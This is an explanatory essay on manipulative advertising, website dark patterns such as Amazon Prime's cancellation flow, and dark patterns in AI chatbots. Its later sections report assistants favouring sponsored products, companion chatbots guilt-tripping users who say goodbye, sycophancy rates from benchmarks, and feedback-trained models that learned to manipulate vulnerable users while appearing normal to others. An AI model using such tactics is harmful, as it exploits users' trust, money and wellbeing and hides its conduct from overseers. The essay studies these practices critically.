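An influence passes the revelation test if it would still work on a person who knew about it. Crisp's aftershave advert probably fails, while the restaurant notices passed easily. The result can depend on what the person is told, since buyers may know they are seeing an advert without knowing how it affects them. Some dubious practices pass the test. Parents know why a supermarket puts sweets beside the till at a toddler's eye level, and many buy them anyway. The test also rules out some harmless practices, such as the fib that gets a friend to a surprise party.

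An influence passes the reflection test if the person would accept it after thinking about how it worked. Aylsworth defends a version from the philosopher John Christman, which requires the thinking to be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In one of Aylsworth's examples, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking, and a hypnotist gets her to quit by working on an unconscious fear. She may well be content with that. But Maya buys things she doesn't need because a social media site has used her psychological profile to stoke her fears, and she would object if she knew. Aylsworth expects most manipulative advertising to fail the test, because few people think a stranger's profit is a good reason to tamper with their desires.

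But a forgiving traveller who learns that a booking site invented its deadline may laugh it off because the room was lovely, even though the site lied. Others resent every advert, including the notice for a Cub Scout jumble sale that Crisp considers harmless and useful. Aylsworth accepts that the verdict can vary from person to person, but that variation makes the test hard for a company with millions of customers to use. If advertising promotes a whole consumer way of life, as the philosopher Lippke argued in 1989, it may also have shaped the values people rely on when they reflect.

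Designers can apply the golden rule by asking whether they would accept the influence if somebody aimed it at them. This test is easy to apply and catches much hypocrisy, but it fails when designers differ from their customers. A slot machine would pass if its designer were a keen gambler who enjoyed playing it, while an honest advert for a butcher would fail if its writer were a vegetarian who didn't want to be persuaded by it. The test improves if designers imagine that they don't know whether they will be the designer or the user, much as the philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of society without knowing their place in it. The gambler would then have to consider the possibility of being a player who can't stop.

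### One flight sold in six ways

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the best flight from Dublin to Lisbon on Friday. Blue, an airline that pays for promotion, charges €170. Its rival Green charges €140. Both fly direct at about the same time and are late equally often. The assistant could promote Blue in any of these ways:

1. It recommends Green, and a box below the answer, labelled as an advert, shows Blue's flight.
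2. It puts Blue first in the list, with the word "sponsored" beside the name.
3. It keeps that label but describes Blue's departure as "a relaxed start to the weekend" and Green's as "10:15".
4. It keeps the label and adds that passengers have complained about Green's delays, leaving out the similar complaints about Blue.
5. It recommends Blue with no label, and nothing reveals the payment.
6. It recommends Blue because the traveller will "feel safer", having confided last month that a rough landing had left them afraid of flying.

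Such cases are realistic. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

The labelled box passes all three tests for nearly everyone. It is also close to current practice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes current adverts as clearly labelled units, with ChatGPT's appearing below the response. Crisp could still object to the advert's content, for instance if it promoted the flight by showing a couple kissing at sunset.

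Putting Blue first is also fair, but less clearly so. The label lets the traveller take the sponsorship into account, and people are used to shops and search engines selling the best positions. But the traveller asked for the best flight, and the first item in the reply looks like the answer. People who see the list as a shop display will accept this more readily than people who see it as advice.

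The warm description fails the revelation test. The traveller can learn from the "Sponsored" label that Blue has paid, but not that the payment changed how the assistant described both airlines. Once they know, "relaxed" becomes much less appealing. Arrington recounts that Theodore Levitt, a Harvard business professor, defended such language by arguing that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure and would enjoy them less if the adverts described only powders and lotions. That defence is reasonable for Blue's own posters but less convincing for a comparison that the traveller asked for, although many travellers and most designers would not mind one flattering adjective.

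Raising doubts about Green fails the reflection test, because the traveller wanted a comparison and got only one airline's faults. Pointing out that the complaints are true and that buyers benefit from hearing about delays would be a good defence only if the assistant had been equally ready to mention complaints about Blue. The golden rule is less decisive here, because designers who work in advertising may be so used to discounting one-sided comparisons that they wouldn't mind one. They probably would mind if they imagined themselves as a tired traveller without that habit.

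Concealing the payment fails the golden rule even for hardened designers, since nobody can make allowances for a payment they don't know about. It would normally fail the other two tests too. The company could cite the restaurant experiment and argue that revealing the payment wouldn't weaken the recommendation, but then it would have no reason to hide the payment. Reasonable people are unlikely to disagree about this case, except over how much the wrong matters when the flight turns out well.

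Using the traveller's fear would be wrong even if the company restored the label. Fear can still sway people who know that somebody is exploiting it, so the labelled version might pass the revelation test. This is a reason not to rely on that test alone. The labelled version fails on reflection, as in Maya's case, and few designers would want something they had confided used this way. When the two flights are equally safe, only Blue benefits from the reminder. People may disagree about similar cases. If Blue really did fly a steadier aircraft, the traveller might be grateful that the assistant had remembered.

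### Salespeople and advisers

A clerk at Blue's airport desk could praise the relaxed start and mention Green's delays without shocking anyone. Travellers can see from the uniform that Blue pays the clerk, so they discount the praise and check Green's price. They would feel differently about a travel agent who promised to find them the best flight and then gave the same speech for a fee from Blue. The promise is false, and it also makes the speech more effective, because people who think their adviser is neutral stop discounting what they hear and stop looking elsewhere.

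A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this duty arises when one party openly or tacitly commits to serving another person's interests and that person has good reason to rely on the commitment. Power over someone is not enough, since employers have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. In Lange's view, a developer can make such a commitment by building an assistant that shows concern for its users and invites them to depend on it. Fiduciary law typically enforces such commitments even where the contract disclaims them, so a disclaimer in the terms of use would not release the developer. The developer can also breach the duty without harming anyone, so the traveller would have a complaint even if Blue's flight was excellent.

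*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the way assistants present themselves. It argues that an assistant advising on small-business loans should reveal that payday lenders fund the platform, just as a doctor who suggests a drug trial should tell the patient about any financial stake in the drug. Erickson would allow an assistant to refuse to answer when the conflict of interest is bad enough, and would forbid companies to use people's confidences in ways that harm those people. The duties would fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, which is Erickson's reply to the objection that a tool can no more have duties than a hammer can.

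By this standard, an adviser's duties begin much earlier than a salesperson's in the flight example. Blue's own chatbot could put Blue first and describe it warmly, but an assistant that offers impartial advice could not do either for money. A small "sponsored" label would not clearly fix this, because the traveller still would not know which flight the assistant would have chosen without the payment.

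Whether a general-purpose assistant has undertaken to advise its users is open to dispute. Erickson acknowledges that assistants currently have no fiduciary duty to their users, and Lange notes sustained criticism of an older proposal to treat online services as "information fiduciaries". A single request for flights to Lisbon looks much like a web search, and a company could reasonably answer it as a salesperson if it made that role clear. Lange considers the assistant's purpose, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they are meant to use it. All three factors suggest that an assistant has taken on an advisory role when someone has used it for months and confided a fear of flying to it.

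## Dark patterns in websites and apps

A company can steer its customers without recommending anything. An airline, for example, can tick the insurance box in advance on its checkout page. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for such designs in 2010, and described them as "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. He collected examples, mostly from shopping and travel sites, to warn users. Researchers have since sorted dark patterns into types and linked most types to a known weakness in how people make decisions.

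### Six types and the weaknesses they use

**Hidden costs** are charges that a site reveals just before payment. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) describes a florist, ProFlowers, that added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" at the last step. By then customers have picked the flowers and typed in an address, and they don't want to waste the effort. Psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. Paying may even be sensible by then, since starting again elsewhere takes time, but the customer chose this florist based on a lower price.

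**Obstruction** makes it slow or difficult to do something the company doesn't want people to do. The usual case is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, which designers call a "roach motel". *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect of obstruction to inertia and hyperbolic discounting, which means giving too much weight to the present. Suppose cancelling a €10 monthly subscription takes twenty minutes of menus. Cancelling would save €120 over a year, but the menus are a nuisance today and the savings come later, so the subscriber puts it off, then does so again the next month for the same reason.

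**False urgency** is an invented deadline or shortage, like the hotel site's restarting clock. People value things more when they seem scarce, and a deadline leaves them less time to compare prices. On the clothing site JustFab, Mathur and colleagues watched a sixty-minute timer run out and found the offer still open. A true deadline can rush buyers too, but they are usually glad to know about it.

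**Preselection** relies on the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option already chosen for them. One electronics shop put insurance in the basket with every laptop. The florist 1-800-Flowers preselected its largest bouquet. This also exploited anchoring, people's tendency to judge later prices against the first one they see, which makes the other bouquets look cheap.

**Nagging** means repeating a request after the user has refused it. It relies on users getting tired of refusing, since the app usually stops asking only when they agree. If users have a one-in-ten chance of giving in each time an app asks for their location, about 65% of them will have agreed after ten requests.

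**Shaming** makes users decline an offer in words they don't like to apply to themselves, such as "No thanks, I hate saving money". It relies on embarrassment and on the framing effect, in which people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. Mathur and colleagues do not class it as covert, because users can see what the site is trying to do. Like the fundraiser's guilt trip, it is a difficult case for the view that manipulation must be hidden.

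### How common they are

To measure how often shops use these designs, Mathur and colleagues built a program that browsed about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites like a customer, adding products to the basket and going to the checkout. Software grouped similar pieces of text from those pages, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common were low-stock messages, with 632 examples, and countdown timers, with 393. There were 169 cases of shaming and only five of hidden costs. The true numbers are higher because the program read only text and could not detect dark patterns that relied on colour or layout.

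Many of these messages could have been true, so the researchers returned to the sites every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the 393 timers either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed open, though the other 236 may have been genuine. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made features of this kind. Two of these companies openly advertised the ability to show deceptive messages.

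Most recently, consumer authorities in 25 European countries checked 314 online traders around the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. According to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), 36% of the traders tried to add optional items to customers' purchases. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that four in ten of those did not clearly ask for consent, or about one trader in seven overall. The check also found that 18% of traders used timers, low-stock claims or similar pressure, and more than half of those proved misleading. One in ten added compulsory fees late in the purchase.

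Other counts are much higher. ICPEN (2024), an international network of consumer authorities, found at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of 642 traders selling subscriptions. Zac and colleagues cite an estimate of 97% for Europe's most popular websites and apps, based on practices that users perceive as dark patterns. These studies looked at different businesses and used different methods, and some defined dark patterns more broadly than others, so the range from 11% to 97% does not show a trend.

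### How well they work

The best-known experiment is in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a large sample of Americans an identity-theft protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. The plan did not exist, but participants believed their own money was at stake until the researchers explained the experiment at the end.

The control group could simply accept or decline the plan. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting, and the only alternative was a button for "other options", which led to a refusal worded to make people uneasy. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people could not skip until a timer ran down, and then a confusing final question. In the control group, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group.

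Everyone was offered the same plan, so its merits can't easily explain the extra sign-ups. The aggressive tricks angered many people, while the mild ones usually did not, so a company that cares about its reputation may do better with mild tricks. It is less certain how many of the people who signed up would have gone on to pay.

Zac and colleagues tested shaming, obstruction and a "false hierarchy" on a made-up trading platform that sold a financial product and asked buyers to pay at once. In a false hierarchy, the seller's preferred option stands out in a bold colour and the other fades into the page. The designs still affected people's decisions, but noticeably fewer people completed the purchase when they had to enter payment details. The designs are therefore probably most effective where a company already has the customer's card number and one click is enough.

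Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated people more susceptible to dark patterns, but Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that income, education or age made a difference. The second finding weakens the case for protecting only groups thought to be vulnerable. So does a later experiment by Strahilevitz and three colleagues, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. More than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake streaming service and made six choices about their privacy. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible. Nagging, preselection, extra clicks and less visible information still led many of these people to give away data.

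### Amazon Prime from sign-up to cancellation

Prime, Amazon's subscription for faster delivery, video and other benefits, costs $14.99 a month in the United States. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their knowledge and then made it hard for them to cancel.

Amazon offers shoppers free delivery with Prime on their way to the checkout. The button for declining reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping", a mild form of the shaming pattern, since few people would describe their own wishes that way. The FTC alleged that the option to buy without Prime was often harder to find, and that in some cases the button that completed the order did not make clear that it also started a subscription. A shopper in a hurry could subscribe without realizing it and find out from a bank statement.

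Amazon staff called the Prime cancellation process "The Iliad", after Homer's long epic poem. It took five pages on a computer or six on a phone, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program*. Customers had to get past offers and reminders that gave them reasons to stay. On each page, they might give up or leave thinking they had already cancelled.

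Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon argued its designs met or exceeded industry standards and that most customers found them clear. However, the FTC quotes internal documents in which employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" and the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". These remarks show that some employees saw a problem, but not how many customers it affected.

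Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial in Seattle. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds but did not admit wrongdoing, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case*. The company must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms better and offer a cancellation process similar to sign-up. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that Amazon will pay for an independent monitor to check compliance, and that Amazon says it had already made the changes, some of them years earlier.

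Lina Khan, who headed the FTC when it brought the case, called the $2.5 billion settlement "a drop in the bucket", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Subscriptions bring Amazon more than $44 billion a year, so the settlement cost it about three weeks of that revenue.

### Designs that capture attention

The kettle buyer's complaint is about one purchase they never meant to make. People who spend three hours on Instagram when they meant to spend ten minutes have a different complaint. They bought nothing, nobody lied to them, and they may have enjoyed most of the videos, but every extra minute let the company show them more adverts.

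Websites and apps rely heavily on three designs to keep people using them. An endless feed loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, which removes the natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user prevents it, so watching becomes the default. Unpredictable rewards keep people checking because the next post might be wonderful, even though most are dull. Skinner's experiments with animals showed that a habit lasts longer when rewards come at irregular intervals than when they come every time, and slot machines pay out on the same principle.

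Researchers studying a hidden fee can ask whether the customer would have agreed to it beforehand, but a feed presents hundreds of tiny choices, and a person may be happy with each of them and still regret the evening they spent scrolling. The harm also builds up over months and differs greatly between people, which makes it harder to measure than an unwanted charge. Scientific American notes that some research finds social media about as addictive as gambling, while other studies find higher well-being among young people who use it in moderation than among those who don't use it. The second result does not prove that moderate use helps, because happier teenagers may find moderation easier.

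Courts began to treat these designs as a source of harm in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and in failing to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded $6 million in the case, which concerned one young woman's health. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Moon's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026) reports that the European Commission preliminarily found in July that the addictive design of the two platforms breaks EU law.

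The largest change came from a settlement between Meta and US states, which had accused it of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and of misleading the public about the risks. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that on 26 August, eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years, and a federal judge signed the judgment the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and let them choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

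The settlement doesn't establish how much harm the features did, and the Los Angeles verdict may not survive the appeal. The settlement's terms differ from Amazon's. A clear button is enough for shoppers who know they don't want Prime, but it would do little for a teenager who wants to watch one more video, so the states asked for time limits.

### Where salesmanship ends

Critics of the term "dark pattern" can fairly say that it makes ordinary selling sound sinister, since shopkeepers were putting up "while stocks last" signs and offering customers the larger size long before the web. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) accepts that the term already carries a negative judgement, so anyone who calls a design a dark pattern has condemned it before giving a reason. Amazon made a version of the critics' objection when it appealed to industry standards,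 although a standard practice can still be unfair.

Most researchers try not to classify honest selling as a dark pattern. Mathur and colleagues exclude free returns and extra product photographs, even though both encourage people to buy. The 2019 draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* distinguishes marketing, which tries to change what people want, from dark patterns, which get people to act against what they want. This distinction works well for the kettle buyer, who never wanted Prime, but less well for false urgency, which makes people want the product more, and for the feed, where users alternate all evening between wanting to stop and wanting to continue. Zac and colleagues consider a design's purpose and who mainly benefits from it. Their test separates dark patterns from a pension scheme that enrols workers by default for their own good, but it doesn't clearly separate them from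 ordinary selling, nearly all of which is meant to benefit the seller.

In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021) reviewed the definitions in 20 papers and concluded that no single definition covered them all. They recommend that researchers state what they think is wrong with a design and choose a method that can detect it. The problem may be that the design leaves individual users worse off, harms society, undermines the aims of a law, or interferes with people's ability to choose for themselves.

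A hotel site might truthfully announce "only two rooms left". To show that the message harms guests' welfare, a researcher would have to find out whether they paid more or got a worse room than guests who never saw it. To show that it harms competition, the researcher would check whether hotels without such messages lose business to worse or more expensive rivals. To assess harm to autonomy, the researcher could apply the reflection test. A true message might well do none of these harms, and then there would be no good reason to call it dark. The criteria do not rank these harms by importance, so two researchers who agree on every measurement may still disagree about a message that hurries people into rooms they like.

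## Dark patterns in chatbot conversation

A chatbot can push people to stay longer, spend money or reveal something private. Because it does this in conversation, the pressure is harder to recognise and much harder to investigate than a pre-ticked box. Mathur and colleagues could check a shop's countdown timer by returning to the same page every four hours, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so researchers have no such page to revisit.

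### From buttons to sentences

A chatbot can adapt its pressure to the reason a person gives, whereas a button that reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" shames every visitor in the same words, and regular shoppers can learn to ignore it. If someone wants to cancel a subscription because they have had a bad month, the chatbot can bring up the bad month, then try flattery or a discount if they still want to leave. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that warns people about such tactics, notes that language models can generate manipulation in real time and tailor it to the user.

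The pressure can also look like care. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for manipulation by products that behave like people. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes an example adapted from a real incident. A user tells an assistant that they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path, and the assistant replies that it is "so proud" of them. One study participant found this reply heart-warming, but felt deceived by it after reading a second version that advised the user to see a healthcare provider.

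An investigator can save a screenshot of a reply that uses a dark pattern, but the chatbot may never word it the same way again, because its replies depend on the whole conversation and partly on chance. To find out how often a chatbot uses a dark pattern, researchers have to hold many conversations with it and count the replies that do.

A chatbot can learn in training to hint at scarcity or guilt-trip users without anyone at the company asking for it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) therefore examines these patterns from the user's perspective, whether or not a designer intended them. The paper adds that some platforms show patterns that others don't, which suggests that companies' decisions matter even when nobody scripted the chatbot's words.

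### A list of 37 patterns

Joshi and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit. They collected dark patterns from research on websites, games, robots and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in products such as ChatGPT and Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Their list, published in May 2026, has 37 patterns in five categories.

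One category covers the collection of personal data. When the researchers told Meta's assistant that they had a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although contractors for Meta have said that they read users' chats. The report classifies Replika's promise of "a companion that truly cares" as misleading information. Its examples of lost autonomy include a ChatGPT answer that ends by offering to reveal one more thing if the user wants to hear it. Its examples of false emotional connection include companion chatbots that discuss films they have supposedly watched.

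The remaining category is about money, and some of its patterns are familiar sales tactics. Replika repeatedly shows a banner for its paid version and tells newcomers that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", above smaller print saying that 10 million people have joined. ChatGPT counts down the messages a user has left with its better model and suggests an upgrade. The report treats this as the company deliberately making its free version worse. That seems harsh, since the better model costs money to run and the countdown at least gives users accurate notice of a limit.

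A complaint about Replika contains a more troubling case. The chatbot sent a user a blurred "romantic selfie". When the user couldn't open it, they got the reply "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". An ordinary shop could also use a tempting picture to sell something, but here the seller is also the user's supposed partner, so refusing the upgrade can feel like rejecting someone.

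The category also includes disguised adverts. ChatGPT was already recommending products before OpenAI announced adverts. Joshi and colleagues complain that users had no way to rule out that money had influenced these suggestions, though they do not show that it influenced any of them.

Other entries are hypothetical. A company could bundle memory, personas and better models into price plans too confusing to compare, and an agent that makes purchases could slip extra items into an order. A company could also threaten to delete a user's conversation history or custom character unless they pay. The researchers had not seen a chatbot do this, but they take the risk seriously because of how users reacted when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. One user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". People who feel that way might pay a great deal to prevent such a loss.

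The list helps readers recognise dark patterns, but it does not measure how common they are, and it includes some behaviour that most users would welcome. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui interior, both asked for the room's dimensions. The report classifies this as "Privacy Zuckering", a term for getting people to share more than they intended. It is hard to advise on furniture without knowing the size of the room, and the report acknowledges that such questions can be helpful. Whether the question is a dark pattern depends mostly on what the company later does with the answer.

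### How often models do it

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure dark patterns directly in *DarkBench*. They wrote example prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, then used language models to produce more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, which produced 9,240 short conversations. Three other language models then judged whether each conversation contained a dark pattern, and human annotators checked a sample of 1,680.

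| Category | What counts | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text the user wants rephrased | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content on request | 55% | 15% to 86% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1% to 76% |
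| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's false beliefs | 13% | 1% to 32% |

The average across all categories was 48%. Later papers often repeat that models show dark patterns in about half of conversations, but this is true only of conversations that researchers designed to provoke them. For example, the retention prompts come from users who say they are lonely and ask for a friend, so a kind reply can easily count against the model. Harmful generation is a problem, but a model that writes a misleading essay at a user's request isn't manipulating that user. The judging models agreed with the human annotators least often on sneaking, the most common pattern, in 72 to 78% of cases.

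The differences between models are more informative, because every model got the same prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which again suggests that developers' choices matter. Brand bias was highest in GPT-4, at 64%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour their own products, but the results don't prove this. A model may also recommend its maker's chatbot because that chatbot appears most often in its training text.

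The newest models in these results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The tests also omitted the private system prompts used in the finished products. A newer benchmark, *CogManip* (2026), tests 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 longer conversations. The results varied widely by strategy and situation, which is a reason to distrust any single score for a model. A language model plays the user in these conversations, so they cannot show whether the manipulation would work on a person.

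### What people recognise and whom they blame

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant saw 11 situations, each with one reply that contained a dark pattern and one that didn't. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative, then explained the pattern to those who had seen nothing wrong.

Participants noticed some patterns far more often than others. Thirty-one of the 34 noticed when an assistant answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products and prices, and 29 noticed when one posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to a needlessly long answer and 17 to excessive flattery. The paper gives two inconsistent overall recognition rates, 82.9% of the patterns and an average of about 7.5 out of 11, which is 68%. Participants who missed a pattern often thought it was normal for a chatbot to be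 polite, agreeable or thorough. People would probably notice less in everyday use, where nobody asks them to look for manipulation and there is no second reply to compare.

Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in about 18% of the cases where they recognised a dark pattern. Almost nobody preferred the product list, but about a third of those who recognised the flattery chose the flattering reply anyway. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which people who could identify a manipulative design said it still influenced them.

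People generally blame companies for dark patterns on websites, but participants in this study were less sure whom to blame for a chatbot's behaviour. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When an assistant backed up its answer with doubtful references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for falling for flattery. Some thought an on-screen disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". People therefore seem to blame a company less when manipulation looks like a malfunction. Shi and colleagues argue that they shouldn't, because people at the company chose how to train and release the model.

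### When the user says goodbye

The clearest evidence that these tactics work comes from companion apps. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts, so they benefit when users stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest ones. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

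The researchers then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

Flourish, a well-being app, gave no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies from other apps suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot acted as if it could physically stop the user or withhold permission to go.

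This audit can't show that the companies wanted such replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters, whose creators may have written some of them to be clingy. But Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Those who got a polite goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. The other four tactics tested also kept people longer, but had smaller effects. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. One participant offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST" when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm.

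People do not seem to have sent the extra messages because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, and anger explained some of the replies to the other tactics. In a second experiment, people who got the teaser did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a normal goodbye, and it made no difference whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. Even the teaser added only about 80 seconds, which would come to about eight hours a year for someone who fell for it every night. However, these were paid participants using an unfamiliar chatbot. People who have confided in a companion for months may find it harder to leave, or may have learned to ignore the pleading.

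Customers may not quit an app over the most effective tactic, the teaser. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm. The teaser averaged 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye. This matches what Luguri and Strahilevitz found with mild tricks on websites.

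### How training can produce flattery

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's preferences, and this can produce flattery that nobody planned:

1. A model writes two replies to a user who wants an opinion on a weak short story. One praises the story and the other explains why the ending fails.
2. Raters choose the reply they prefer. Suppose they choose the praise 55 times out of 100.
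3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It learns to give praise a slightly higher score.
4. Over many rounds, they adjust the first model so that its replies score higher.

In this way, raters' slight preference for praise over criticism can become a strong habit in the model, even though they never asked for flattery. If raters favor praise 55 to 45, the standard formula gives it an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. Training usually balances the score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If that penalty has a weight of 0.05, then in theory the odds of praise rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. A model that praised weak stories one time in ten would then praise them about six times in seven. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier.

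A company can also train its model on what users do, for example by rewarding replies that keep the conversation going. The teaser in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would earn a high reward under this rule. Also rewarding enjoyment might not correct this, because people's enjoyment was about the same with and without the teaser. The experiment does not show that any companion app trains its model this way.

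*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate those who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who read a few hundred ordinary conversations might see little wrong with such a model.

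Later studies have found related side effects. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. Joshi and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to recommend products more favourably than their internal assessments warrant. As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose reward models that penalise empty agreement and favour well-supported disagreement. That would probably help with the short story, though some users would like the assistant less.

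### Warmth that people want

Many people want a chatbot to be warm, and some want to talk to it for hours. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and improved well-being. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, participants who chose the flattering reply often knew it was flattery, and one described it as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". An adult who enjoys a compliment without taking it seriously has little to complain about, but the situation is different for a user who believes the praise. The CDT report also mentions a user whose chatbot persuaded him over several weeks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He felt deeply betrayed when he learned the truth.

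The time people spend with a chatbot cannot show whether its conversations are manipulative, because good conversations also last longer. A more informative test would randomly assign users to the same chatbot with or without a particular tactic, then compare their loneliness, spending and contact with friends some months later. Comparing heavy users with light ones is less reliable. The CDT report cites a study that links extensive use to greater loneliness, but lonely people may also be more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

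Researchers could also find out what users choose once they know about the tactic. Joshi and colleagues recommend showing people how much time they spend and offering a version of the chatbot without the emotional language. If most people kept the warm version after trying both, that would be good evidence that they value it. If they switched off the pleas at goodbye but kept the friendly tone elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that users want the pleas.

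If a companion chatbot expresses affection or hurt mainly when the user tries to cancel, those expressions probably serve the company. Warmth that stays the same whether the user stays, leaves or declines to pay may simply be what the user wanted. Researchers could test for this difference by running the same conversation many times, with and without an attempt to cancel, and comparing the replies.

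## Adverts written or performed by AI

Companies also use AI to make adverts for Facebook, WhatsApp and ordinary websites. People who see these adverts are not talking to an assistant, and may not know that AI helped make them. A language model can rewrite a slogan hundreds of times at almost no cost, and a video model can generate a face and voice to speak it. Advertisers could use these tools to show each person the version most likely to persuade them, or to invent people who recommend the product.

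### One advert rewritten for each person

Personalised persuasion takes two steps. The advertiser first estimates something about a person, such as how outgoing they are, from their Facebook likes, card spending or posts. Someone then writes a message to suit that kind of person. Software could already do the first step, but the second still needed human writers. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could replace them.

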